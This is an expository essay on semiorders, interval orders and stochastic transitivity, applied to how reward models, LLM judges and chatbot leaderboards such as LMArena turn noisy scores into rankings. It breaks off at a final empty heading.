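# Estimation noise and threshold indifference in learned agents

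## Preference orders with and without a threshold

In a semiorder, one option ranks above another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed margin. Options whose scores lie within that margin count as equal. Psychologists and economists developed the idea to describe people who cannot detect small differences. The same structure may appear in learned agents, which are systems, such as chatbots or game-playing programs, that estimate from data how good their options are and rank them by those estimates. The estimates contain error, which can easily exceed the difference between two close estimates.

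Suppose a tea drinker likes sweeter tea but can only taste a difference of more than one gram of sugar. Cup A holds 5 grams, cup B holds 5.7 and cup C holds 6.4. The drinker is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, because each pair differs by only 0.7 grams. But C has 1.4 grams more than A, so the drinker tastes the difference and prefers C to A.

The standard theory of utility assumes that indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C must also be indifferent between A and C. Economists rely on this assumption when they group equally good bundles of goods and draw indifference curves through them. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that the theory requires people to discriminate perfectly between utilities, which they cannot do, and worked out axioms for a kind of indifference that need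 not be transitive. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, likewise described the standard assumption as one of "virtually perfect discriminating power".

Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's coffee example. An experimenter prepares 401 cups of coffee for someone who prefers one cube of sugar to five. The first cup contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person will be indifferent between any cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but the last contains five cubes' weight of sugar, and the person prefers one cube to five. The idea is older than Luce's paper, though the name is not. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations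 for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, find it in work by Wiener from 1915 and by Armstrong from 1939.

Writers disagree about whether threshold indifference is a failure of rationality. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) lists a limit of discernibility among the ways people deviate from rational preference. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* instead treats the transitive model as an idealisation that sets the just noticeable difference (psychologists' term for the threshold) to zero. The second view fits learned agents better, because no agent trained on finite data has exact values to compare.

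### Four kinds of order

Strict preference, written x ≻ y and read "x beats y", means that an agent judges x better than y. It is asymmetric, so x ≻ y rules out y ≻ x. Indifference, written x ~ y, means only that neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x holds. This definition covers situations that ordinary speech distinguishes. The two options may be equally good, they may differ by too little to notice, or they may differ in ways that the agent cannot weigh against one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats the last of these as a gap in the ranking rather than as indifference, and notes that some such gaps close once the agent learns or reflects more.

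Each of the following kinds of order has a numerical rule. The letter u stands for a score and δ for the threshold.

| Order | x ≻ y exactly when | Small case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak order | u(x) > u(y) | Scores 3, 3 and 5: the third option beats the other two, which are level |
| Semiorder | u(x) − u(y) > δ, with one fixed δ > 0 | Scores 5, 5.7 and 6.4 with δ = 1: the third beats the first, and no other pair has a winner |
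| Interval order | low(x) > high(y), where each option has an interval [low, high] | Intervals [1, 2], [4, 5] and [0, 10]: the second beats the first, and the third neither beats nor loses to either |
| Strict partial order | every score in a list is higher for x than for y | Score pairs (4, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4) and (1, 3): the first beats the second, the third beats the fourth, and no other pair has a winner |

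A strict partial order need only be asymmetric and transitive (if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z). On a finite set, any such relation fits the rule in the table for some list of scores.

Each kind in the table includes the one above it. A weak order on finitely many options is also a semiorder, with a threshold smaller than the smallest difference between unequal scores. A semiorder is an interval order whose intervals are all equally wide, with option x having the interval from u(x) to u(x) + δ. Interval orders are transitive because if x's interval lies wholly above y's, and y's wholly above z's, then x's lies wholly above z's.

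Weak orders are the partial orders that satisfy negative transitivity, which means that if x ≻ y, then any third option z either loses to x or beats y. Benavoli and Azzimonti include this property in their definition of strict preference, as do many economists, so their "strict preference" is already a weak order. The tea drinker's preferences violate it because C beats A, but B neither loses to C nor beats A. *Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups* (2017) equivalently describes weak orders as the partial orders that never contain a ranked pair plus a third option that is unranked against both.

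A weak order depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing function of u represents it as well as u does. A semiorder also depends on their spacing. Squaring the sugar weights 5, 5.7 and 6.4 keeps them in order but gives roughly 25, 32.5 and 41, so with a threshold of 1, one option in every pair would now be preferred. Changing the unit leaves the semiorder the same, as long as the threshold is converted too.

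A preference order can be a semiorder even if its threshold varies. Luce allowed the threshold to depend on the level of utility, through what he called just noticeable difference functions. The classic example is Weber's law, from 1834, under which the just noticeable difference is proportional to the size of the stimulus. Suppose a taster needs 10 per cent more sugar to notice a change. Then x ≻ y when s(x) > 1.1 × s(y), where s is the weight of sugar. Taking logarithms gives log s(x) − log s(y) > log 1.1, which is a fixed threshold on the new score log s.

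Interval orders become necessary when the threshold varies with the option itself rather than with its score. Two options with similar scores can then have intervals of very different widths. We should expect this in a learned agent whose training data covered some options well and others hardly at all.

The threshold can also depend on both options, so that x ≻ y when u(x) − u(y) > σ(x, y). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relation on a finite set fits this rule if and only if it has no cycles. This condition is very weak and doesn't guarantee transitivity. Suppose three options score 2, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 0.5 for neighbouring options and 3 for the outer pair. The first option beats the second and the second beats the third, but the first does not beat the third. Pair-specific thresholds matter when errors are correlated, because the error in a score gap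 then depends on which two options are involved.

### The Scott–Suppes theorem and two forbidden patterns

Everything so far started from scores and derived verdicts. With an agent one often has only the verdicts. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, worked out when a set of verdicts could have come from scores and a threshold. They simplified Luce's axioms to three conditions, which have to hold for all options x, y, z and w:

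1. No option beats itself.
2. If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y.
3. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

Their theorem is that a relation on a finite set satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a function u such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1. (The 1 is only a choice of unit.)

The second and third conditions each forbid an arrangement of four options. In the 2+2 pattern, a beats b and c beats d, but no option in either pair beats an option in the other. In the 3+1 pattern, a beats b and b beats c, while d neither beats nor is beaten by any of the three. Fishburn proved that interval orders are exactly the partial orders without a 2+2 pattern, a result that Wiener anticipated in 1914 according to *Interval Orders with Two Interval Lengths* (2017). Semiorders are the partial orders with neither pattern.

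Intervals cannot produce a 2+2. Suppose a beats b and c beats d. If the lower end of a's interval is at least as high as the lower end of c's, then a's interval also lies above d's, so a beats d. If c's lower end is higher, then c beats b. Either way, a member of one pair beats a member of the other, which a 2+2 does not allow. The four score pairs in the last row of the table form a 2+2, so no assignment of intervals could reproduce their order. An agent that compares responses on two criteria, and ranks a pair only when both criteria agree, can therefore have preferences that do not form an interval order.

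Four options with the intervals A = [1, 2], B = [4, 5], C = [7, 8] and D = [0, 10] form the 3+1 pattern. C ranks above B and B ranks above A, while D overlaps all three and is unranked against each. This relation is an interval order by construction, but it is not a semiorder, because no assignment of single scores with a common threshold δ can represent it. C's score would have to exceed B's by more than δ, and B's would have to exceed A's by more than δ, which would put C's score more than 2δ above A's. But D's score would have to be within δ of both A's and C's, so C's score could be at most 2δ above A's.

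D's interval is ten times as wide as the others, but it only has to be a little wider than B's. To overlap both A and C, it must reach from the top of A to the bottom of C, and B fits strictly inside that space. Longer ladders imply larger differences in width. *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders with Interval Lengths* (2017) discusses Fishburn's theorem that a partial order can be represented by intervals with widths between 1 and a whole number k exactly when it has no 2+2 and no ladder of k + 2 rungs beside a single unranked option. With k = 1 this is the Scott–Suppes theorem. With k = 2 the longest ladder allowed beside the single option has three rungs.

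Scott and Suppes point out that one can check for a semiorder by examining options four at a time, however many there are. Four options make six pairs, and each pair has three possible verdicts, so there are 729 possible sets of verdicts. Of these, 219 are strict partial orders. Removing the 12 that are 2+2 patterns leaves 207 interval orders, and removing the 24 that are 3+1 patterns leaves 183 semiorders. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite the same totals. Only 75 are weak orders. A judge that picked one of the three verdicts at random for every pair would produce a semiorder about a quarter of the time, so finding one among four options is poor evidence that the judge has a threshold.

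The proof of the theorem also gives a method for finding scores. Scott and Suppes order the options from worst to best and assign scores in that order. Options that do not beat the bottom one get scores from 0 up to but not including 1. Every later option gets a score more than 1 above the highest option that it beats and, unless it beats everything below it, less than 1 above the lowest option that it fails to beat. For the three cups of tea, this method gives 0, 1/2 and 4/3. The scores 5, 5.7 and 6.4 are spaced differently but produce the same verdicts, so verdicts on just three options only loosely constrain the scores.

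Without the restriction to finite sets, the result can fail. *Interval orders and reverse mathematics* gives a counterexample with an endless rising sequence of options, each beating all the earlier ones, and one more option that beats them all. This order contains neither forbidden pattern, but each step up the sequence adds more than 1 to the score, so the top option would need a score larger than every finite number. This problem doesn't arise for an agent choosing between a handful of candidate responses.

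### The weak order inside a semiorder

An agent with a threshold gives no verdict on A against B when their scores are close, but its other verdicts may still show which score is higher. In the tea example, C beats A but does not beat B, which is a reason to place B above A. Likewise, C beats A but B does not, which places C above B. The full order is therefore C, B, A, even though the drinker could not separate C from B or B from A directly.

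Scott and Suppes turn this into a general rule. Under it, x ranks at least as high as y if every option that beats x also beats y, and x beats every option that y beats. For a semiorder, this rule always gives a weak order that keeps every strict preference and also separates pairs that the semiorder leaves level. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020), a paper on methods for sorting options into categories, notes that the weak order is the same whether one starts from "at least as good as" or from its strict part.

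The rule could fail only if comparisons with different third options gave conflicting orders for x and y, and the Scott–Suppes conditions prevent that. Suppose some z beats x but not y, which favours y, while x beats some w that y does not beat, which favours x. Since z beats x and x beats w, the third condition requires y to lose to z or beat w, and either contradicts what we supposed. The second condition rules out the other kinds of conflict in a similar way. In an interval order, such conflicts can occur. In the example above, C beats B but not D, which puts D higher, while B beats A but D does not, which puts B higher. D's interval starts lower than B's and ends higher, so the rule gives no single order for the two.

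How much of the hidden order can be recovered depends on which third options are available. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two options have scores of 5 and 5.2. A higher-scoring third option can separate them only if it scores more than 6 and at most 6.2, so that it beats the first but not the second. A lower-scoring one has to score at least 4 and less than 4.2, so that the second beats it but the first does not. Each window is exactly as wide as the gap between the two scores, so the closer the scores are, the less likely it is that an available option will separate them. With enough options, some will fall within even narrow windows, which helps explain why *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* can describe utility functions as almost unique when thresholds are positive.

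A semiorder is compatible with an exact utility. The scores in the semiorder rule are real numbers, and only the comparison between them is coarse. An agent that declares two responses equal may have assigned them different values, and its comparisons of each with other responses can reveal the difference.

### Scores, comparisons and noise in learned agents

Much of the work on training language models from human preferences relies on a reward model. Human raters mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train the reward model, a neural network that gives each response a single numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, models preferences with much the same techniques as the older statistics of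 paired comparison.

The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a rater prefers x to y as the logistic function of the score gap:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 0.2 gives 55 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

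One way to derive the formula is to suppose that the rater adds fresh random noise to each score and picks whichever total is higher. If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the result is exactly the logistic function. Gaussian noise gives a slightly different curve, the probit.

There is no threshold in this model. The probability climbs smoothly from one half as soon as the gap is above zero, and the basic formula has no outcome for a tie, though later versions add one. It belongs to a separate line of work. Horan, in *Threshold Luce Rules*, describes how Luce proposed two theories of imperfect discrimination in the late 1950s, the threshold theory of 1956 and a theory of choice probabilities in 1959, whose two-option case has the Bradley–Terry form. The first led to the literature on just noticeable differences and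 the second to the literature on discrete choice. Benavoli and Azzimonti keep the two apart in the same way, with one model for a just noticeable difference and others for noise. Choice frequencies can still carry information about gaps. Scott and Suppes suggested in 1958 that if people choose x over y at a rate close to one half, x and y are close in utility, and the Bradley–Terry model makes this exact. (Its probabilities also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, one of several consistency conditions on choice rates with a known connection to semiorders.)

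A language-model judge is a general language model used in place of a separately trained scorer. Someone prompts it to grade one response or to choose the better of two, often allowing "tie" as an answer. Its answers may not be based on a stable score.

Some of the error in reward models and judges is fixed at training time. Once trained, a reward model gives the same prompt and response the same score every time. Suppose the true values of responses x and y are 5.0 and 5.1, and the model's errors on them are +0.3 and −0.1. The model scores them 5.3 and 5.0, so it always ranks x first. Averaging repeated queries doesn't help, because they all contain the same error. Comparing the scores directly gives a weak order, which is transitive and will rarely contain a tie, even though it ranks x and y incorrectly.

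Other variation is redrawn at each query. A language-model judge that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same prompt. If its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with the true gap of 0.1, y would win about 525 comparisons out of 1,000. Averaging over repeated queries does reduce this random error, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries. A single round of answers may well contain cycles, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x, even though the answers come from a consistent set of scores.

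Neither kind of error produces indifference by itself. Comparing fixed scores produces a winner unless the scores are exactly equal, and a noisy comparison also produces a winner, though not always the same one. Something else has to turn small gaps into "no preference". It might be a margin that an engineer writes into the code, a required level of statistical confidence, or a tendency that the judge learned in training.

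A real judge usually has both kinds of error. Its answers vary from one query to the next, and training has biased their average. Repeating a query a thousand times therefore gives a precise estimate of the judge's own preference, but can still leave the true order of x and y unknown.

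## Which decision rules turn noise into a threshold

An agent's estimates become preferences only through a rule that sets how far apart two estimates must be. The simplest rule compares the scores directly. Others require a fixed margin between them, a high enough probability of choosing x over y, non-overlapping confidence intervals, or a score gap that is large relative to its uncertainty. These rules can produce different kinds of order from the same noisy estimates.

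### Comparing the scores directly

If an agent stores one score s(x) for each option and ranks options by score, the ranking is a weak order however large the errors in the scores are. It satisfies negative transitivity because, if x beats y, any third option z either loses to x or beats y. If s(z) is below s(x), z loses to x. Otherwise s(z) is at least s(x), which is above s(y), so z beats y.

Rounding the scores creates ties but no threshold. Many judges grade in whole numbers, so underlying scores of 5.4, 5.6 and 6.4 become 5, 6 and 6. The second response then ties with the third, which is 0.8 away, and beats the first, which is only 0.2 away. Indifference is still transitive, because all responses with the same grade tie with one another.

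### Requiring a fixed margin

A fixed margin δ on the stored scores gives a semiorder by definition, and errors in the scores affect only which semiorder it is.

More noise widens the threshold δ only because the engineer chooses δ to allow for it. Suppose the errors on different options are independent and normal, each with standard deviation σ. The error in a score gap then has standard deviation √2 σ. An engineer who wants to declare a winner between two equally good options at most 5 per cent of the time would set δ to 1.96 × √2 σ, or about 2.77σ. If σ is 0.2, the threshold is about 0.55.

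Each response has to keep the same score in every comparison, and a language-model judge that grades both responses afresh each time may not meet this requirement. With a margin of 1, such a judge might grade x and y at 7 and 5.5, then y and z at 6.5 and 5, then x and z at 6.2 and 6. Then x beats y and y beats z, but x and z tie, so the verdicts are not even transitive. Grading each response several times, storing the average and applying the margin to the averages makes the verdicts a semiorder again.

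### Requiring a high choice probability

When an agent's answers vary from query to query, we can describe its preference between x and y by the probability P(x, y) that it chooses x over y. We can say that x ≻ y when P(x, y) is greater than some level q. The level must be at least one half, because otherwise x ≻ y and y ≻ x could both hold.

The kind of order that results depends on how the probabilities for different pairs fit together. There are three standard conditions, all of which apply when P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least one half:

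- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least the larger of the two.

If the agent chooses x over y with probability 0.6 and y over z with probability 0.8, the minimum for P(x, z) is 0.5 under the weak condition, 0.6 under the moderate one and 0.8 under the strong one. He and Natenzon use this example in *Moderate Utility*, but they add some strict inequalities to the moderate and strong conditions. Ryan (2016) notes in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* that other authors also use "strong" for the stricter version, so the term's meaning depends on the paper. The version above is enough for what follows.

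Strong stochastic transitivity has an equivalent form that is easier to work with. If P(x, y) is at least one half, then P(x, z) ≥ P(y, z) for every z. In other words, the option that wins head to head also does at least as well against every third option. Ryan gives a proof that goes back to Davidson and Marschak in 1959. In one direction it has three cases:

- If P(y, z) is at least one half, the strong condition gives P(x, z) ≥ P(y, z) directly.
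- If P(y, z) is below one half and P(x, z) is not, there is nothing to prove.
- If both are below one half, then the agent usually chooses z over x, and chooses x over y at least half the time. The strong condition gives P(z, y) ≥ P(z, x), which is the same as P(x, z) ≥ P(y, z).

With this form, the three Scott–Suppes conditions for a semiorder follow quickly:

1. P(x, x) is one half by convention, so no option beats itself.
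2. Suppose x ≻ y and z ≻ w. If x does at least as well as z against every option, then P(x, w) ≥ P(z, w) > q, so x ≻ w. If instead z does at least as well as x, then P(z, y) ≥ P(x, y) > q, so z ≻ y.
3. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z, and take any w. If w does at least as well as y against every option, then P(w, z) ≥ P(y, z) > q, so w ≻ z. If instead y does at least as well as w, this includes their comparisons with x, so P(x, w) ≥ P(x, y) > q and x ≻ w.

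Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees a semiorder at every level q, but it is not necessary. The proof requires only that, of any two options, one does at least as well as the other against every third option. Fishburn called this property weak independence, and an agent can have it without being strongly transitive. Suppose cups A, B and C contain 5, 5.7 and 6.4 grams of sugar, and the tea drinker tosses a coin whenever two cups taste the same. The drinker chooses A over B half the time and B over C half the time, but never chooses A over C. This violates even weak stochastic transitivity, yet any level q that is at least one half but less than 1 recovers the original semiorder.

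#### Bradley–Terry scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if three options have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option is 0.62 for each neighbouring pair and 0.73 for the outer pair. With a threshold of q = 0.7, the top option beats the bottom one and the middle option ties with both, as with the three cups of tea.

The logistic function exceeds q exactly when the score gap exceeds ln(q / (1 − q)). For q = 0.7, the probability rule is therefore the same as a fixed margin of 0.85. With q = 0.6 the margin falls to 0.41 and all three pairs have a winner, while with q = 0.75 it rises to 1.10 and none do. The Bradley–Terry model has no threshold until someone picks q, and the threshold's size depends on both q and the amount of noise. If the rater's noise doubled while the true values stayed the same, the margin for q = 0.7 would double to 1.69.

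All of this assumes that we know the probabilities. In practice we estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, and the observed frequencies may break the condition even when the probabilities satisfy it. Suppose we compare each pair ten times and declare a winner when one option wins at least eight. The top option then beats the bottom one about 47 per cent of the time, and each option beats the one just below it about 21 per cent of the time. About 2 per cent of the time, the top option beats the middle one and the middle one beats the bottom one, but the top one doesn't beat the bottom one.

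#### One order, many thresholds

Bradley–Terry probabilities are a small part of the strongly transitive class. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a buyer who compares four cars in pairs. The buyer chooses the first over the second with probability 6/8, the third over the fourth with probability 5/8, the first over the third with probability 7/8, and the second over the fourth every time. In their explanation, the buyer always takes a car that is much more fuel-efficient and otherwise chooses by comfort.

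No model based on score gaps can reproduce these numbers. The first car's lead over the second would have to be larger than the third's lead over the fourth. Adding the gap between the second and third cars to both leads would make the first car's lead over the third larger than the second's lead over the fourth. The buyer would then be surer about the first car against the third, but the numbers show the buyer is surer about the second against the fourth.

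The probability rule still gives a semiorder at every confidence level q, but the scores must change with the level. At q = 0.7 the first car beats the second while the third and fourth are tied, so the gap between the first and second must be larger than the gap between the third and fourth. At q = 0.9 the second car beats the fourth while the first and third are tied, so the gap between the third and fourth must be the larger one. The cars rank the same at both levels but their spacing differs, so a threshold estimated at one level may be of little use at another.

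Roberts (1969), in *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency*, studied families of relations like this one. The relations could be the preferences of several people or of one person at different times. Roberts compared several definitions of probabilistic consistency for preferences. Almost all of them turned out to be equivalent, and they all mean, more or less, that the relations form a consistent family of semiorders.

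#### When strong transitivity fails

With only moderate stochastic transitivity, the probability rule still gives a strict partial order. Fishburn showed in 1973 that the rule gives a strict partial order at every level from one half up exactly when P(x, z) is at least the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z) whenever both are above one half. Under this condition, if P(x, y) and P(y, z) both exceed the level q, then so does P(x, z). Conversely, if P(x, z) were smaller than both, then at a level just below the smaller of them, x would beat y and y would beat z, but x would not beat z.

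Weak stochastic transitivity guarantees even less. He and Natenzon note that it allows P(x, z) to be 0.51 when P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both 0.95. At q = 0.9, x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. Strict preferences still cannot form a cycle, because they all agree with the ranking that the weak condition provides.

Without weak transitivity, preferences can also form cycles, even if every source of the choices is consistent. Suppose three reward models rank three responses in the orders x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Two of the three rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x. An ensemble that decides by majority vote can therefore have cyclic preferences even though each of its members has a weak order.

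Raising q to two thirds or above removes the cycle in this example, because no pair then has a winner. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) shows that stricter levels do not always help. The paper turns choice probabilities into definite choices by keeping every option at least λ times as likely as the most likely one, where λ is between 0 and 1. For a pair of options, this is the same as setting q to 1/(1 + λ). In the paper's example, an agent chooses x over y with probability 4/5, y over z with probability 2/3, and z over x with probability 2/3. Below q = 2/3, there is a cycle. From 2/3 up to 4/5, x beats y and the other pairs are level, so the verdicts are consistent.

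At levels of 4/5 and above, neither option in any pair wins. But when the agent chooses from all three options at once, it picks x and z with probability 6/13 each and y with probability only 1/13. At levels between about 0.80 and 0.86, y ties with each of the others in pairs, but the rule excludes it when all three are available. A rule can therefore be consistent across pairs and still conflict with the agent's choices from larger menus.

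### Cutting a learned distribution over rankings

Some machine-learning systems rank a fixed list of labels, such as ten kinds of sushi in the order a customer will like them. When the system is unsure about two labels, it may be better to leave them unranked. An earlier method trained an ensemble of rankers, took the share of members that put one label above another, and kept only the preferences with a share above a threshold q. Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, note that these shares need not obey any form of transitivity, so the method had to search for a q high enough to avoid cycles and then add any missing preferences that transitivity required.

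They proposed fitting a probability distribution over complete rankings instead. The probability that x ranks above y is then the total probability of all the rankings that place it there. They used two classic distributions:

- The Plackett–Luce model gives each option a positive weight and builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next option with probability proportional to its weight. The probability that x ranks above y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the score.
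- The Mallows model has a central ranking, and the probability of any other ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the centre. One common measure of distance, due to Kendall, counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues proved in *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models* that both models give a strict partial order at every level from one half up. For the Mallows model, they assume that swapping a correctly ordered pair never moves a ranking closer to the centre, which holds for most common distances. They also showed that, of two options, the one nearer the top of the central ranking does at least as well against any third option below both. We can extend this to third options in the other positions, which gives the property that the semiorder proof needs, so both models give semiorders.

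For any fixed level above one half, the Plackett–Luce model can produce any semiorder if its weights are chosen suitably. Ignoring the options' names, there are 14 semiorders on four options and 16,796 on ten. The Mallows model with Kendall's distance can produce only 4 and 10 of these. Its probabilities depend only on how many places apart two options are in the central ranking, so the rule becomes a fixed margin in ranks. The model can treat neighbours as too close to call, but it cannot treat the top two as close and the next two as far apart.

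Cheng and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 customers' rankings of sushi. The ensemble method could rank at most about 40 per cent of the pairs. The new methods could rank anywhere from none to all of them, and were somewhat more accurate when ranking the same share of pairs.

### Requiring separate confidence intervals

Another common rule gives each option a confidence interval and declares x ≻ y only when x's interval lies wholly above y's. The resulting relation is an interval order by definition. It is certain to be a semiorder if all the intervals are equally wide, but they rarely are, because some options have been compared far more often than others.

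A public leaderboard of chatbots provides a good example. LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, shows people answers from two anonymous models, collects their votes and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. Documentation for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, lists ratings and 95 per cent intervals for ten models from data released in July 2025. Here are four of them:

| Model | Rating | Interval |
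| --- | --- | --- |
| grok-4-0709 | 1093.3 | 1078.4 to 1108.3 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 1079.4 | 1072.9 to 1085.9 |
| grok-3-preview-02-24 | 1071.3 | 1063.7 to 1078.9 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1061.3 | 1055.3 to 1067.2 |

The interval rule ranks o3 above gemini-2.5-flash, which is rated 18 points lower. It does not rank grok-4 above grok-3-preview, which is rated 22 points lower, because grok-4's interval is more than twice as wide as o3's. No fixed margin on these ratings could produce both results. The rule's rankings of the ten models still form a semiorder, because they contain no 3+1 pattern, but the semiorder's scores are spaced differently from the ratings.

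The width of the intervals also depends on the statistical method. In July 2025, LMArena began to give more weight to comparisons of models that appeared less often, which widened the intervals and produced more ties even though the models had not changed (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). The intervals also allow only for error that the statistical model includes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in one new kind of comparison favoured the model on the left, so Arena had to add a term to the statistical model to correct for this.

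#### Arena's rank spread

LMArena used to report only an optimistic rank for each model, which was 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay wholly above its own. This favoured new models, because their wide intervals had high upper ends. On 14 November 2025 the company announced that each model would instead have a unique rank, based on its score alone, and a rank spread from its best possible rank to its worst. The best rank is calculated the same way as the old optimistic rank. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. LMArena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

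This is not the same as a tie under the interval rule. Take three models with the intervals A = [5, 6], B = [1, 2] and C = [0, 5.5]:

| Model | Interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | [5, 6] | 1 | 2 |
| B | [1, 2] | 2 | 3 |
| C | [0, 5.5] | 1 | 3 |

A's interval lies wholly above B's, so the interval rule ranks A above B. But both spreads include rank 2, so A and B are tied under LMArena's definition. A is second only if C's true score is above A's, and B is second only if C's true score is below B's, so they can't both be second. The spreads overlap because each is computed separately, with its own assumption about C.

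The same thing happens with the real ratings. Among the ten models in the July 2025 list, o3 could rank as low as ninth and gemini-2.5-flash as high as sixth, so their spreads overlap even though their intervals do not.

A rank spread is an interval, so the spread rule also gives an interval order on any fixed list of models. It ranks no pair that the confidence intervals leave tied, and it often ranks fewer pairs than they do. But how it ranks two models can depend on a third. Without C, A's spread is just rank 1 and B's is just rank 2, so the rule ranks A above B. Adding C makes them tie, even though it adds no information about A or B. The scores and intervals are therefore a better guide to whether one particular model is better than another, and the uncertainty of the gap between their scores is better still.

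### Comparing the gap with its own uncertainty

Requiring two scores' intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the gap between the scores directly. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of σ₁² + σ₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two scores. The interval rule in effect uses σ₁ + σ₂, which is larger. On the July 2025 list, deepseek-r1-0528 leads gemini-2.5-flash by 13.2 points, and their 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly. If their errors were independent, a gap of 9.4 points would be significant at the same level.

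Under a more direct rule, x ≻ y when m(x) − m(y) > k × sd(x − y), where m is the estimated score, sd(x − y) is the standard deviation of the error in the difference, and k is a chosen multiplier such as 1.96. This is the usual statistical test of a difference, and it allows the errors to be correlated in any way.

The rule is always transitive. The gap between x and z is the gap between x and y plus the gap between y and z. If the errors in those two gaps have standard deviations a and b and correlation r, the error in the total has variance a² + b² + 2rab. Since r is at most 1, this variance is at most (a + b)², so sd(x − z) ≤ a + b. If x beats y and y beats z, the two gaps exceed ka and kb. Their sum then exceeds k(a + b), which is at least k × sd(x − z), so x beats z.

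This guarantees a strict partial order but not an interval order. Suppose four options have independent errors and k = 1. Options x and y have estimated scores of 0.9 and −0.8, both with standard deviation 1. Options z and w have estimated scores of 0.1 and 0, both with standard deviation 0.05.

| Pair | Gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and y | 1.7 | 1.41 | x ≻ y |
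| z and w | 0.1 | 0.07 | z ≻ w |
| x and z | 0.8 | 1.00 | none |
| x and w | 0.9 | 1.00 | none |
| z and y | 0.9 | 1.00 | none |
| w and y | 0.8 | 1.00 | none |

This is a 2+2 pattern, which no set of intervals can produce. The example uses k = 1, but multiplying the scores by any other k gives the same verdicts. A learned agent could easily face this situation, with two options it knows little about and two it has measured very precisely.

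#### Correlated errors

Correlated errors can also produce this 2+2 pattern, even when every score's error has the same standard deviation. Suppose that standard deviation is 1, and the agent is comparing two drafts of an email and two drafts of a poem. The two drafts of each text share most of their wording, so a mistake about one probably affects the other. Say their errors have a correlation of 0.98, while errors on the email and the poem are independent. The standard deviation of a gap is then 0.2 between drafts of the same text and 1.41 between an email and a poem. If the better draft of each text scores 0.3 and the worse one scores 0, then with k = 1 the better draft beats the worse draft of the same text, but no email draft beats a poem draft or vice versa.

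If all the errors have the same standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, every gap has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The rule then uses a fixed margin and gives a semiorder. With σ = 1 and k = 1, the margin is 1.41 when the errors are independent and 0.45 when ρ = 0.9. Shared errors cancel in the gap, so an agent that overrates every response by a similar amount may still distinguish close ones.

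He and Natenzon retell an older story with the same structure, which Luce and Suppes attribute to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't choose between it and the pony. If the child always chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to always choose it over the pony too. Moderate transitivity only requires the child to choose it over the pony at least as often as they would choose the plain bicycle over the pony.

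Experiments have found the same effect. Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. Similar shapes are easier to compare, and the inmates picked a slightly larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time over one of similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over one whose shape differed more. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas, but at q = 0.7 the larger rectangle beats only the one of similar shape.

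Researchers disagree about how often people violate the strong condition. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox, which rejected the standard score-based models but concluded that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review that found it "frequently violated", while the weak and moderate conditions mostly held. The choice of options may explain part of the difference, since He and Natenzon's examples all compare options that vary in similarity.

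#### Moderate transitivity and the triangle inequality

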